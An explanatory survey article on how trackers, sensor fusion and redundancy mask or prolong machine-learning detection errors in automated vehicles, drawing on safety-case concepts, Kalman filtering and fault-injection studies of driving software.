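# Masking of machine-learning errors by tracking, sensor fusion and redundancy

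## Wrong model outputs, masking and hazards

Automated vehicles use machine-learning models to interpret sensor data, and these models make mistakes. Many of the mistakes never affect what the vehicle does, because another part of it compensates: software that remembers earlier detections, another sensor, or a second model doing the same job. Engineers call this masking. It matters for safety assessment because a designer who can count on masking can accept a less accurate model. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the accuracy target for a learned component as a trade-off between the cost of collecting data, the resulting error rate, and the cost of mitigating errors elsewhere in the design. Masking credit is the reduction in risk or required accuracy that a safety analysis claims on the grounds that errors will be masked.

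*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) analyses a simple case of masking. An automated car drives at 40 km/h towards a car that has stopped in its lane. Its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, scans the surroundings ten times a second. A learned object detector turns each scain into a set of boxes, one for every car, pedestrian or cyclist it finds. The automated car starts to brake gently about 35 m from the stopped car. Suppose the detector then misses the stopped car in one scan and finds it again in the next. The tracker, the program that receives the detector's boxes, already has a record of the stopped car from earlier scans, and it deletes an object only after nine consecutive scans without a detection. The stopped car therefore stays in the automated car's model of the road, the planner keeps requesting deceleration, and the brakes stay on.

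### The processing chain and its two basic errors

The chain in this example runs from sensor to learned model to tracker to planner to actuator. A tracker links detections over time into objects with a position, a speed and a history. The planner chooses a path and a speed, and the actuators (brakes, steering, motor) carry them out. Most automated vehicles also perform sensor fusion before or after tracking, combining data or detections from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings. Real systems are more complex. The typical architecture that the National Academies reproduce has eight computer-vision components in its perception part alone, and the fusion module that takes their outputs may also be a learned model.

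A frame is one sensor reading together with the model's output for it. Within a frame, a detector can make two basic errors. A missed detection (false negative) is a real object that the model does not report. A false detection (false positive) is a reported object that does not exist, such as a lane marking that a lane detector reports where there is only road debris. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) attributes missed detections to poor generalisation, degraded sensor input, and timing faults between components. Models also misplace objects, confuse pedestrians with cyclists, or produce correct outputs too late.

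Developers usually summarise missed detections as recall, the share of real objects that the model finds. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) points out that high recall does not translate directly into safe operation, nor low recall into unsafe operation. Masking is one reason, because a missed detection lowers recall by the same amount whether or not the tracker bridges it.

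### What hazard analysis and safety cases are for

A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to harm, such as approaching a stopped car without braking. Hazard analysis is a systematic search for such states and their causes. In HAZOP, a long-established method, a team of experts divides the system into parts and combines each part with guide words such as "no", "more" or "early", asking what would follow from each deviation. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) applies a version of this method to an underwater robot that finds its dock with a camera and a learned detector. In one row of the analysis table, the deviation "no action" leads to the hazard "erratic trajectory". One possible cause is a brief loss of camera data, and one mitigation is an acoustic guidance system that duplicates perception with a different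 sensor, so that it can cover for the camera.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It has to connect claims about the whole vehicle with measurements of its parts, and Salay and colleagues found that earlier work lacked this connection. One published template has a sample claim about crashes per million miles and another that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images, but no argument linking the two. Linking them requires determining how many of the errors in the remaining 13% affect the vehicle's safety, which depends partly on masking.

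Regulators now ask for this kind of argument. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. The regulation is built around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers will also need audited safety management systems (UN News, 2026). The text is not yet final because countries have six months, running into 2027, to object (United Nations treaty notice, 2026).

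### What counts as masking

Masking occurs when later parts of the system absorb a wrong model output, so that the resulting action is as safe as if the output had been right. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define an error as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and stress that many errors never do. Redundancy may stop the error, or the system may never need the faulty state or may overwrite it before using it.

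To check whether an error was masked, one can ask whether the vehicle would have acted differently without the tracker or the second sensor. In the stopped-car example, it would have released the brakes for a tenth of a second. This check helps to distinguish masking from three other reasons why a wrong or imperfect output does no damage.

Some errors are harmless because of the traffic situation. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) contrasts a missed parked car 50 m away in the next lane with a missed vehicle 10 m straight ahead. Standard detection metrics penalise both equally. The distant miss needs no tracker to make it safe, since the right action is the same with or without the parked car, so nothing has masked it. (Risk models handle such situations separately, as a probability of their own.)

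Other errors do no harm because the system detects them and gives up the task. For example, a monitor might find that the detector's output violates a safety bound, and the vehicle then slows down or pulls over. This may be as safe as masking, but under masking the vehicle continues as it would have with a correct output. A system can also detect and mask the same error, for example by comparing two models, logging their disagreement and continuing with the better answer. When an error is masked without being detected, it does not show in the vehicle's behaviour, which is how latent faults build up.

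Some outputs are imprecise but good enough. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) derived requirements for a system that keeps a car in the centre of a 3.7 m motorway lane, using a camera, a learned lane detector, a lane tracker and a steering controller. The estimate of the car's sideways position may be off by up to 0.66 m, so an estimate that is 0.3 m off meets the requirement, and no later component has to correct it. Another requirement in the study does involve masking. When the camera yields no current lane markings, the tracker may extrapolate from earlier ones for up to 0.94 seconds.

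### Hazard contribution modes

Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, define terms for relating a model's outputs to hazards. An output is expected if it is in line with the performance that developers specified and saw during validation, and unexpected if nobody anticipated or observed it before deployment. It is accurate if it falls within set bounds of the right answer, and "with error" otherwise. An output with error is "not accurate" if it still meets the component's requirement and "failed" if it violates the requirement. An output is hazardous if it pushes the system past a safety threshold. Only hazardous outputs are hazard contribution modes, of which there are four.

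| Mode | Example given by Smith and colleagues |
| --- | --- |
| Expected and accurate | A lane detector precisely locates old markings that no longer apply, and the car drifts into the neighbouring lane |
| Expected with error | Sensor errors make the lane boundary seem farther away than it is, and a steering correction takes the car out of its lane |
| Unexpected and accurate | An aircraft banks left to avoid a collision, as its training rewarded, while the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right |
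| Unexpected with error | A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background, and the car does not brake |

The missed frame in the stopped-car example is "with error" but non-hazardous, so by definition it is not a hazard contribution mode. The classification has a branch for outputs that have failed without being hazardous, but none of the five sample errors in the diagram illustrating the scheme belongs to it.

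Smith and colleagues do not apply this definition consistently. As mitigation, they recommend architectural mechanisms "to reduce or mask the impact" of a mode after it has occurred, but under the definition, successful masking would have prevented the mode from occurring. The two passages are consistent only if they place the threshold at different points. If the threshold is set at the model's output, with no allowance for the tracker, the missed frame is a hazard contribution mode that the tracker then mitigates, but if it is set at the vehicle's behaviour, the same frame is non-hazardous from the start. Either convention is workable, but an analyst who uses the tracker to relax the model's threshold and then lists it as a mitigation has counted it twice.

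### The same error in a different system

Nobody can classify an error as hazardous by looking at the model alone. In the worst case that Salay and colleagues found by physical analysis and simulation, a collision becomes unavoidable if braking is interrupted for 0.48 seconds, or five frames at ten frames a second. Their tracker bridges nine missed frames before braking stops, so the detector has to miss the car in at least 14 consecutive frames to cause a crash.

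A run of eight consecutive misses has no effect with the nine-frame tracker. If an engineer retunes the tracker to delete objects after three frames, perhaps to remove false detections sooner, the same eight misses leave five frames without braking, and in the worst case the car crashes. The error has then become a hazard contribution mode, although the detector has not changed. Such settings vary between systems. The driving software in *ADPerf* (2025), for example, deletes an obstacle only after more than a second without a detection. A second sensor that still detects the stopped car could make the error harmless again.

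This complicates safety cases. Salay and colleagues designed theirs so that retraining the detector directly affects only the claims about frame-level error rates, but a new tracker changes the number 14 and therefore the definition of a dangerous pattern of errors.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) later adopted the same scenario, with its nine-frame tracker and five further misses before a crash. It counts any single miss inside a region of interest ahead of the car as a hazardous misperception. A tally of such frames is a poor measure of how often the vehicle is in danger, because the tracker masks an isolated miss, though the rule may be sensible for a monitor that has to judge each frame as it comes.

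### Two hard cases

Sometimes an error is masked only by luck. Suppose a filter that smooths the brake signal for passengers' comfort happens to hold the brakes on through a short gap in detection. Avižienis and colleagues would call this unintentional redundancy, as opposed to protective redundancy, which designers add to tolerate faults. They consider it hard or even impossible to build a system without any redundancy. By the definition above, the filter has masked the miss, because a later part of the system absorbed it. If the car was already braking for a red light, the miss was harmless but not masked, because no part of the system absorbed it.

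Lucky masking does mask errors, but it is a poor basis for masking credit. Nobody specified or tested how the filter behaves in a detection gap, and an engineer who later makes the brakes more responsive has no reason to know that safety depended on that behaviour.

The harder case is a miss that delays braking but does not cause a collision. Suppose the detector fails to report the stopped car just when braking should begin, before the tracker has any record of it, and detects it half a second later. At 40 km/h the vehicle has travelled another 5.6 m. With the figures from Salay and colleagues, it can still stop at the usual 4 m gap by braking at about 2.5 m/s² instead of 2.0, which is within its maximum of almost 2.9. In their worst case, the interruption is almost the same length, but it starts less than 20 m from the stopped car and the vehicle accelerates while it lasts, so full braking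 afterwards comes too late.

Strictly, the early miss was not masked. The planner made up for the lost time by using some of its braking reserve, which could have led to a crash on a slippery patch or with another vehicle close behind. The outcome was non-hazardous in the sense used by Smith and colleagues, provided the vehicle stayed within its safety threshold, but masking is a stricter condition.

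In highway simulations for *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the perception system lost the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds. Emergency braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The minimum time to collision (the time left before impact if neither vehicle changed speed) fell from 1.9 to 0.7 seconds. Counting every collision-free run as masked would give a masking rate of about 73%. The rate under the strict definition is probably much lower, but it cannot be calculated from collision counts alone.

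## How object tracking absorbs or prolongs detection errors

The tracker is usually the first component that can mask a detector's errors. A few of its settings determine which errors it masks, and the same settings can prolong a brief error.

### The tracking loop

A widely copied tracker design is SORT, from *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (2016). The survey *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) gives its loop in pseudocode. In every frame, SORT

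1. predicts where each tracked object should be by now,
2. matches the new detections to these predictions,
3. corrects each matched track with its detection,
4. adds one to the "lost" counter of each unmatched track, and deletes the track if the counter has reached a limit,
5. starts a new track for each unmatched detection.

Steps 1 and 3 use a Kalman filter, an algorithm that maintains an estimate of an object's state together with the uncertainty of that estimate. In *aUToTrack* (2019), a tracker built for a self-driving competition, the state x consists of seven numbers: the object's position in three dimensions, its velocity along the ground in two, and the width and height of its box in the image. A matrix P holds the uncertainty. The prediction step is

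x′ = F x
P′ = F P Fᵀ + Q

F moves the object forward by one frame at its current velocity, so a car 30 m away that is closing at 10 m/s will be 29 m away a tenth of a second later. Q adds some uncertainty, because real objects brake and turn. When a detection z arrives, the filter corrects the prediction:

K = P′ Hᵀ (H P′ Hᵀ + R)⁻¹
x = x′ + K (z − H x′)
P = (I − K H) P′

H selects the quantities that the detector measures, R is the noise expected in those measurements, and I is the identity matrix. The gain K sets how far the estimate moves towards the detection. In one dimension, K is P′/(P′ + R), so the estimate moves only part of the way and one badly placed box has a limited effect. If the prediction and the detection both have a variance of 1 m², K is 0.5, and a detection 1 m beyond the predicted position moves the estimate by half a metre.

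If the detector misses the object, the filter has no measurement z and skips the correction. It assumes the object keeps moving at its last estimated velocity, and the uncertainty P grows with every missed frame. Engineers call this coasting, and it lets the tracker keep a track through missed detections. It works well for a stopped car but less well for a pedestrian who turns round.

In the matching step, SORT compares boxes by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the best overall pairing, as *An Analysis of Kalman Filter based Object Tracking Methods* (2025) explains. Newer trackers add further rounds of matching. *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026), which covers drone video, matches high-confidence detections first and then tries to match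 the remaining tracks to low-confidence ones. This lets the tracker use the weak detection that a half-hidden person may produce, instead of coasting.

### Confirmation and deletion

To avoid passing every false detection to the planner, most trackers treat a new track as tentative until the detector has found the object in M of the last N frames. Published settings vary widely. *SWTrack* (2024) starts a track after two observations and deletes it after four frames without one. *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) confirms a track once it has five detections and is half a second old. It deletes a confirmed track after 0.5 s without a detection and a tentative one after 0.2 s. SORT's original limit was one lost frame, according to *Comparative study of multi-person tracking methods* (2023), so with that setting it masks hardly any missed detections.

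Some designs use other criteria for confirming or deleting tracks. In *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025), a track needs many recent detections to be confirmed but only a few to be kept. *Integrated Gaussian Processes for Robust and Adaptive Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) also deletes tracks whose position has become too uncertain.

| Change of setting | Error it masks | Price |
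| --- | --- | --- |
| Require more detections for confirmation | Brief false detections | Real objects reach the planner later |
| Wait longer before deletion | Longer runs of missed detections | Ghosts last longer, and coasted positions drift |
| Assume more detector noise (larger R) | Scattered position errors | Slower response to real braking or turning |
| Accept matches over a larger distance | Boxes that jump | More confusion between neighbouring objects |

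If errors are independent from frame to frame, confirmation filters out most false detections. Suppose a detector reports a car at one spot on an empty road in 1% of frames, and the tracker confirms a track after three detections in five frames. The probability of at least three false detections in a given five-frame window is 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² plus two much smaller terms, or about 0.00001. At ten frames a second, the detector would produce 360 false detections an hour at that spot, while the tracker would confirm a false car about once in five hours.

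The drawback is that the tracker also needs at least three frames, or 0.3 s, to confirm a real car. A vehicle at 40 km/h covers 3.3 m in that time. If the detector misses a car in 5.2% of frames, about 15% of real cars will take longer to confirm because the detector misses them in at least one of their first three frames.

In *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026) measured the trade-off between confirming tracks quickly and excluding false objects, using recordings from a robot moving among pedestrians on a university campus. They gave the same lidar detections to six open-source trackers and to their own, PedRefTrack. After 0.2 s, Fast-Poly had established a stable track for 45.0% of the pedestrians who came into view, against 29.4% for PedRefTrack, which confirms tracks more selectively. By 0.4 s, both had reached about 47%. PedRefTrack's output was slightly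 more precise (41.3% against 39.8%), so on these data the delay reduced false objects only slightly.

Once a false detection has been confirmed, the deletion rule can prolong it. Suppose that a false detection lasts three frames, just long enough for confirmation, and that the tracker deletes objects after nine missed frames, as in the stopped-car example. A detector error lasting 0.3 s then causes the planner to receive a phantom car for about 0.9 s. The tracker can also keep reporting a real car for a short time after it has turned off the road.

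### Errors that repeat from frame to frame

The assumption that frames are independent matters even more for missed detections. Suppose a tracker deletes a car after the detector misses it in nine consecutive frames, and the detector misses it in 5.2% of frames overall. If frames are independent, the probability that nine misses in a row start at a given frame is 0.052⁹, or about 3 in a trillion. If a miss is instead followed by another miss with probability 0.9, and the overall miss rate stays the same, the probability is 0.052 × 0.9⁸, or about 2%, which is roughly eight billion times higher. Many of these nine-frame runs belong to the same long gap, but even if each gap is counted only once, the tracker would lose the car about every 45 seconds at 10 frames per second.

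Recall is 94.8% in both cases, but the average gap lasts barely more than one frame in the first case and ten frames in the second. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) uses the same kind of model, a Markov chain with two states, "detected" and "missed", to generate realistic gaps for simulation. It sets the miss rate and the average duration separately, with durations of up to 10 s.

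False detections can persist too. If each false detection in the earlier example were followed by another with probability 0.8, the 360 false detections an hour would form about 72 runs, of which 64% (0.8²) would last at least three frames. The tracker would then confirm a false car about 46 times an hour instead of once in five hours.

Some trackers use probabilities instead of counters, but the usual formulas still treat frames as independent. *BASE* (2023) describes the standard approach, in which the tracker keeps a likelihood ratio for each track. The tracker raises the ratio after each detection and multiplies it by 1 − P_D after each miss, where P_D is the probability of detecting a real object. If P_D is 0.95, three misses multiply the ratio by 0.000125.

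*Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes a case from KITTI, a public driving dataset, in which a detector misses a distant dark car for three frames and then detects it again. If the tracker gave the car a 0.999 probability of existing before the misses, a formula that treats detection errors in different frames as independent lowers that probability to 0.11. Motro and Ghosh instead model whether each object is detectable as a hidden state that tends to persist from one frame to the next. If the car has become undetectable, further misses provide no evidence about whether it is there, so the probability falls only to 0.875.

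They treated persistent false detections similarly, by tracking them as objects that may be "genuine" or "false". In one scene, the detector mistook a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles for a car, with a confidence of only 0.15. A simplified calculation that assumes independent errors gives a 99.8% probability that the car is real after four such detections. The modified tracker can use the fact that false objects rarely move and tend to disappear when seen from another angle.

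On ten KITTI scenes with 281 vehicles, the change for false detections helped far more than the "detectable" property, the change for misses. Removing the change for false detections lowered the tracking score (MOTA, which combines misses, false detections and identity switches) from 86.6 to 81.4 with a strong detector and from 74.7 to 60.6 with a weaker one. Removing the "detectable" property lowered it by only 0.2 and 1.3 points, respectively. Motro and Ghosh suggest that the strong detector left few unexpected misses to explain, since their tracker already calculated which cars were hidden behind others.

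### Why detectors repeat their mistakes

A learned detector produces similar outputs for similar inputs. At 40 km/h and ten frames a second, a vehicle moves only 1.1 m between frames, so whatever caused a miss in one frame is usually still in view in the next.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys causes of detection errors. An object may belong to a class that is missing from the training data, such as a dog crossing the road when the model was trained without a class for dogs. An object of a known class may also look unfamiliar, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter clothes when the training images came from summer. Fog, snow, low light and sensor faults degrade the input. Each of these causes is likely to last longer than a tenth of a second.

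*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) lists distance, occlusion and clutter as factors that limit how much information about an object reaches the sensor. Occlusion can last as long as the vehicles keep their relative positions, and glare as long as the camera faces a low sun. *TRIM* (2026) notes that detection failures often develop gradually, for instance as an occlusion grows, so its monitor tracks the detector's internal activations over several frames. Earlier monitors for lidar detectors evaluated each frame separately.

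### How long the errors last

Common accuracy scores reveal little about how long detection errors last. *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking* (2016) proposed a measure of how often an object switches between detected and missed, divided by the number of opportunities to switch. An object that the detector misses in every frame never switches, so it counts as perfectly stable. The driving dataset *nuScenes* (2019) introduced a more useful measure, the longest gap in each track, because many short interruptions may be more acceptable than losing an object for several seconds. *PEM* (2023) makes the same point with an example of two vehicles, in which the one detected more erratically has the shorter gaps.

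Some measured errors last far longer than any of the deletion limits above. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* compared the output of three perception systems with human annotations. One system, which combines lidar and cameras, failed to report a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. In another scene it missed the vehicle ahead for 38 annotated frames, or about 19 seconds at two annotations a second. A different system tracked a phantom object about 20 m ahead for 19 seconds.

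These cases were chosen as illustrations, so they show how long errors can last but not how often they last that long. The comparison also counts an object as missed if its reported position is more than 2 m off, so the systems may have detected some of the "missed" vehicles but put them in the wrong place. Still, a tracker that can bridge nine missed frames covers only 0.9 s at ten frames a second. Raising that limit to 16 s would make the tracker report many objects that aren't there.

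Some objects never get a track because the detector never finds them. *Tracking the Trackers* (Leal-Taixé, Milan and colleagues, 2017) analysed 48 sets of results from pedestrian trackers on a shared benchmark. In 18% of the pedestrians' trajectories, the detector missed the person in every frame. Discarding the 10% of detections with the lowest confidence raised this share to 55%, so a confidence threshold can leave the tracker with no detections of many more pedestrians.

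Leal-Taixé and colleagues also found that trackers removed false detections well, but most barely reduced the number of misses. Many increased it by 20–30% because they removed correct detections along with false ones. The detectors in that study are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The trade-off remains, however, because confirmation rules still discard real objects that are detected only briefly.

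### How well trackers bridge real gaps

Keeping a track alive masks a missed detection only if the tracker's predicted position is roughly right. Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados tested this on gaps in pedestrian detection that followed at least half a second of continuous detection. A tracker passed if it reported the pedestrian in the right place and under the same identity throughout the gap.

After one second without detections, SimpleTrack still passed in 45.4% of cases and PedRefTrack in 37.0%, while the other five trackers each passed in less than 1%. When given the pedestrians' true identities and movements, PedRefTrack passed in 86.8% of cases, so poor motion prediction and matching probably account for many of its failures.

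The figures are very low partly because of how long each tracker was set to coast. The researchers tuned the trackers for HOTA, a standard score for detection and association accuracy, and extended coasting only until that score began to fall. A tracker tuned for a benchmark may therefore drop undetected objects much sooner than a safety engineer would want.

The test is also strict in requiring an IoU of at least 0.30, which a box 0.6 m wide fails if it is about 0.3 m too far to one side. A robot might well brake for a pedestrian whose estimated position is off by that much, so some of the test's failures would still count as masked errors. Cars should also be easier to predict than people in a crowd.

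Trackers were much better at recognising a pedestrian after a detection gap than at reporting the pedestrian's position during it. Fast-Poly reported a valid position throughout only about 0.2% of half-second gaps, but assigned the right identity afterwards in 78.9% of them. Keeping the same identity preserves the object's speed and history. In the highway simulations in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, by contrast, the controller treated the returning vehicle as newly detected and braked late.

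PedRefTrack handles position and identity separately. When detections of a pedestrian stop, it keeps reporting a predicted position for 0.5 to 2 s, depending on how accurate its recent predictions for that pedestrian were. It keeps the pedestrian's identity for up to 2.5 s if the pedestrian was moving, or 5 s if not. This eases the trade-off between covering missed detections and prolonging false ones, because the planner does not have to act on a predicted position that is no longer reliable.

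Whether misses are scattered or consecutive also matters for other uses of tracking data. *Driving Video Retrieval for Complex Queries with Structured Grounding* (2026) removed detections from a system that searches driving videos. Removing half of them at random lowered the system's accuracy from 73.2% to 70.2%. Removing consecutive detections lowered it to between 62.6% and 67.5% across three levels of severity.

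### Errors that a tracker cannot average out

Filtering reduces random position errors. If each frame has an independent error of 0.3 m, averaging nine frames reduces it to 0.1 m. But if the detector places a car 0.3 m too far away in every frame, the average is also 0.3 m off, and the Kalman filter's estimated uncertainty shrinks around the wrong position. A growing error is worse because it is tracked as motion. If the error in the measured distance grows by 0.1 m per frame at ten frames a second, the tracker's estimate of how fast the object is moving away will eventually be 1 m/s too high. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* simulates such drift in position and angle, among other faults.

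*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) groups missed detections with distance and speed errors that make a situation look safer than it is, because their effects on safety are similar. A tracker can correct a bias only if it can estimate it. Motro and Ghosh's tracker, which combined a camera with a sparse lidar, did this by storing an estimate of the camera's distance error for each vehicle. If a tracker relies on a single sensor with a constant bias, it has no other readings to compare with that sensor's.

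Recent tests have started to include this kind of error. Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados tested trackers on progressively worse artificial detections, in which every pedestrian's box had a persistent offset plus a smaller random error in each frame. In the mildest setting, the typical offset in heading was 0.5 radians (29°), five times the random error. PedRefTrack and Fast-Poly lost the least accuracy as the errors grew.

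A heading error does the most harm during a gap in detections if the tracker assumes that a vehicle moves in the direction it faces. With a heading that is 29° off, the tracker would place a car travelling at 10 m/s almost 5 m to one side of its true path after one second without detections.

A wrong class can also persist. If the detector labels a cyclist as a pedestrian in most frames, a vote over the track's history keeps the wrong label. The class may also affect the predicted motion. *Integrated Gaussian Processes for Robust and Adaptive Multi-Object Tracking*, for example, computes a separate prediction for each class an object might belong to.

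The tracker itself causes identity switches. When two objects pass close to each other, the matching step can assign one object's detection to the other's track, which then carries the wrong speed and history. In the pedestrian tests, trackers failed more often to keep one identity for a full second when the nearest neighbour was closer. As that distance fell from 0.7–0.8 m to 0.3–0.4 m, the failure rate rose by 2.3 percentage points for PedRefTrack and 13.5 for the worst tracker.

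Trackers can make errors even when detections are perfect. *A2RL Vmax* (2026) ran a standard Kalman tracker on the annotated positions of racing cars, so there were no detection errors. The tracker performed well overall, but when the recording car turned sharply, the other cars' apparent motion changed too fast for the filter, and tracks broke up or switched identity.

Trackers that follow a single object by its appearance can drift off it while still reporting a box. In one video in *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026), this happens when a motorcycle passes in front of a tracked car. The paper proposes a statistical test that accumulates evidence of failure over successive frames and raises an alarm. *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* tries to prevent the problem. When a low-confidence detection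 is used to continue a track, its tracker updates the object's position but not its stored appearance, which might otherwise pick up features of whatever is in the way.

### Learned trackers and end-to-end models

Learned components now handle parts of the tracking loop. CenterPoint, a lidar detector described in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), processes consecutive frames and predicts each object's velocity directly, so a tracker no longer has to derive it from past positions. *TrajectoryFormer* (2023) uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to choose between possible trajectories for each object. It still starts tracks using hand-set thresholds that depend on the detector and the dataset. With CenterPoint as the detector, a car detection needs a confidence of 0.2 to start a track in nuScenes but 0.8 in the Waymo dataset.

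It is unclear whether learned velocities make false tracks shorter-lived. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* compared CenterPoint, which uses learned velocities, with a system that uses a Kalman tracker, AB3DMOT. On nuScenes, the Kalman system produced fewer false car tracks (36,239 against 40,172), but they lasted longer, and the total speed lost to the braking they would have required was 51% higher. On Argoverse 2, CenterPoint's total was more than twice the Kalman system's. The two systems used different detectors, so the tracker alone cannot explain either result.

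Other models merge detection and tracking completely. In many of them, the network carries a set of numbers for each object from frame to frame, and learned layers determine whether to keep tracking it. End-to-end driving models also train perception and planning together. Such a model can learn that a car which has just passed behind a truck is still there, which a fixed counter cannot represent. But it may have no explicit deletion limit that engineers could use in calculations like those above. The number of missed frames it bridges may vary with the scene and change with retraining, so engineers have to measure it again for every version.

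Merging detection and tracking into one model also removes a separation that helps mask errors. In SORT, a detector failure leaves the motion model intact, so coasting continues. In a merged model, the same degraded input can affect both the detection and the memory that should compensate for it. For example, *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) delayed the camera images reaching a recent tracking model by three frames, and the model's MOTA score fell by 73%.

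## Which errors reach the vehicle's controls in tests and crashes

Researchers measure how many errors a driving system absorbs by injecting errors into its components and observing how the vehicle behaves. The absorption rate is the share of injected errors after which the vehicle's behaviour stays safe. This rate is an upper limit on the masking rate because it also counts errors that did no harm for reasons other than masking.

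The rate also depends on which errors the researchers inject, where in the processing chain they inject them, and what they count as unsafe.

### Random and targeted faults

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2019) corrupted data inside two complete driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's open-source Apollo, while the systems drove simulated cars through six motorway and city scenarios. They counted a run as hazardous if the car came within 1 m of the nearest obstacle in its path or strayed more than 0.8 m from the centre of its lane.

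Jha and colleagues ran about 5,000 experiments with randomly chosen faults, and none produced a hazard. In 2,400 of them, the researchers flipped bits in the graphics processor's calculations. Of these faults, 1.9% changed the steering, throttle or brake commands, and the car recovered every time. Another 7.35% made the driving software crash or hang. The researchers expected backup systems to handle those cases but did not test this, so the finding of no hazards covers only faults that left the software running.

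They then searched deliberately for dangerous faults. They defined 41 types of fault, such as deleting an obstacle or setting the throttle to its maximum, and considered each type in each of 2,400 scenes (single camera frames) in three Apollo scenarios. This gave about 295,000 candidates, far too many to simulate at nine minutes each, so they trained a statistical model to predict the car's motion just after each fault. They then selected the 561 faults predicted to make the car's stopping distance longer than the free road ahead. In simulation, 460 of these caused hazards, almost all collisions with a pedestrian.

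The 460 faults fell in only 68 of the 7,200 scenes. Typical scenes were the moments when the software first registered a pedestrian or the car began to brake. The 460 faults are about 0.16% of all candidates, so a random sample of 1,000 candidates would contain only one or two. The true share may be higher, since nobody simulated the faults that the model did not select.

These faults were corrupted values, often forced to an extreme, and many entered the processing chain after the components that mask perception errors. Faults in the throttle command accounted for 24% of the 561. Another 15% changed an obstacle's class after sensor fusion, whereas none of the faults the model selected changed the class reported by the camera alone. This difference is consistent with fusion masking errors from a single camera, but it is a prediction of the model, not a test result.

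Longer-lasting faults were more dangerous. When Jha and colleagues injected random values for 10 to 100 consecutive frames, they still recorded no hazard, but in one Apollo scenario the car's largest deviation from the lane centre grew from 0.34 m to 0.7 m. The absorption rate was therefore 100%, even though the car had used up most of its margin. Some faults that held the throttle at its maximum for 20 to 30 frames, roughly three to four seconds, led to hazards.

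### Errors modelled on real perception

With a perception error model, researchers can test errors more like those of a learned detector. The simulator produces a list of every object's true position, and the error model removes or shifts some of the objects before the planner receives the list.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* applied such models to Apollo as it followed another vehicle towards a red light. The share of runs without a collision rose as Apollo received the lead vehicle's position in more frames, but stopped rising at about 75% of frames. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more, and Apollo could avoid a collision even with few detections if each gap was short enough.

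In the scenario with a pedestrian crossing the road, the error model reported the pedestrian in every frame, so recall was 100%. But with a set probability, it made the software treat the detection as a new object. As that probability approached 50%, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, did not predict the crossing and did not brake. The paper compares this failure with a test vehicle's fatal collision with a pedestrian in March 2018.

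In another test, with a pedestrian standing in the road, Apollo failed even when its perception was perfect. An analyst has to exclude such runs when calculating an absorption rate, because perception errors did not cause the failure.

The later study *PEM* fitted its error models to real data by running Apollo's perception software on recordings from nuScenes and comparing the output with human annotations. It then simulated each combination of sensors and scenario 500 times. The car came within 1 m of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2% of runs with only a camera, and in none with lidar alone or with camera, lidar and radar together.

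The camera model had detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, but in the wrong place. This seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which random position errors had little effect on safety. The results may differ because the fitted models can include a constant bias, which does not average out over successive frames, and because an object counted as detected if its reported position was within 10 m of the true one.

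When a slower vehicle drove ahead of the camera-only car, the share of runs with a near-collision fell from 99.2% to 59.0%. The extra vehicle made the car drive more slowly, which gave it more time to react. An absorption rate measured in one traffic situation may therefore be very inaccurate for another. The simulations also lack a comparison with a real car, which *PEM* describes as necessary for proper validation.

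Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, ran real learned models in the simulation instead of a statistical substitute. A detector and a lane-finding network gave a cruise-control system the distance to the car ahead and the position in the lane. Three roads, six weather settings and three steering controllers made 54 scenarios. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure with the learned models. The nine safe scenarios were exactly those with clear skies. The researchers had deliberately made the fog and rain settings extreme, and the system they describe has no tracker that could have helped.

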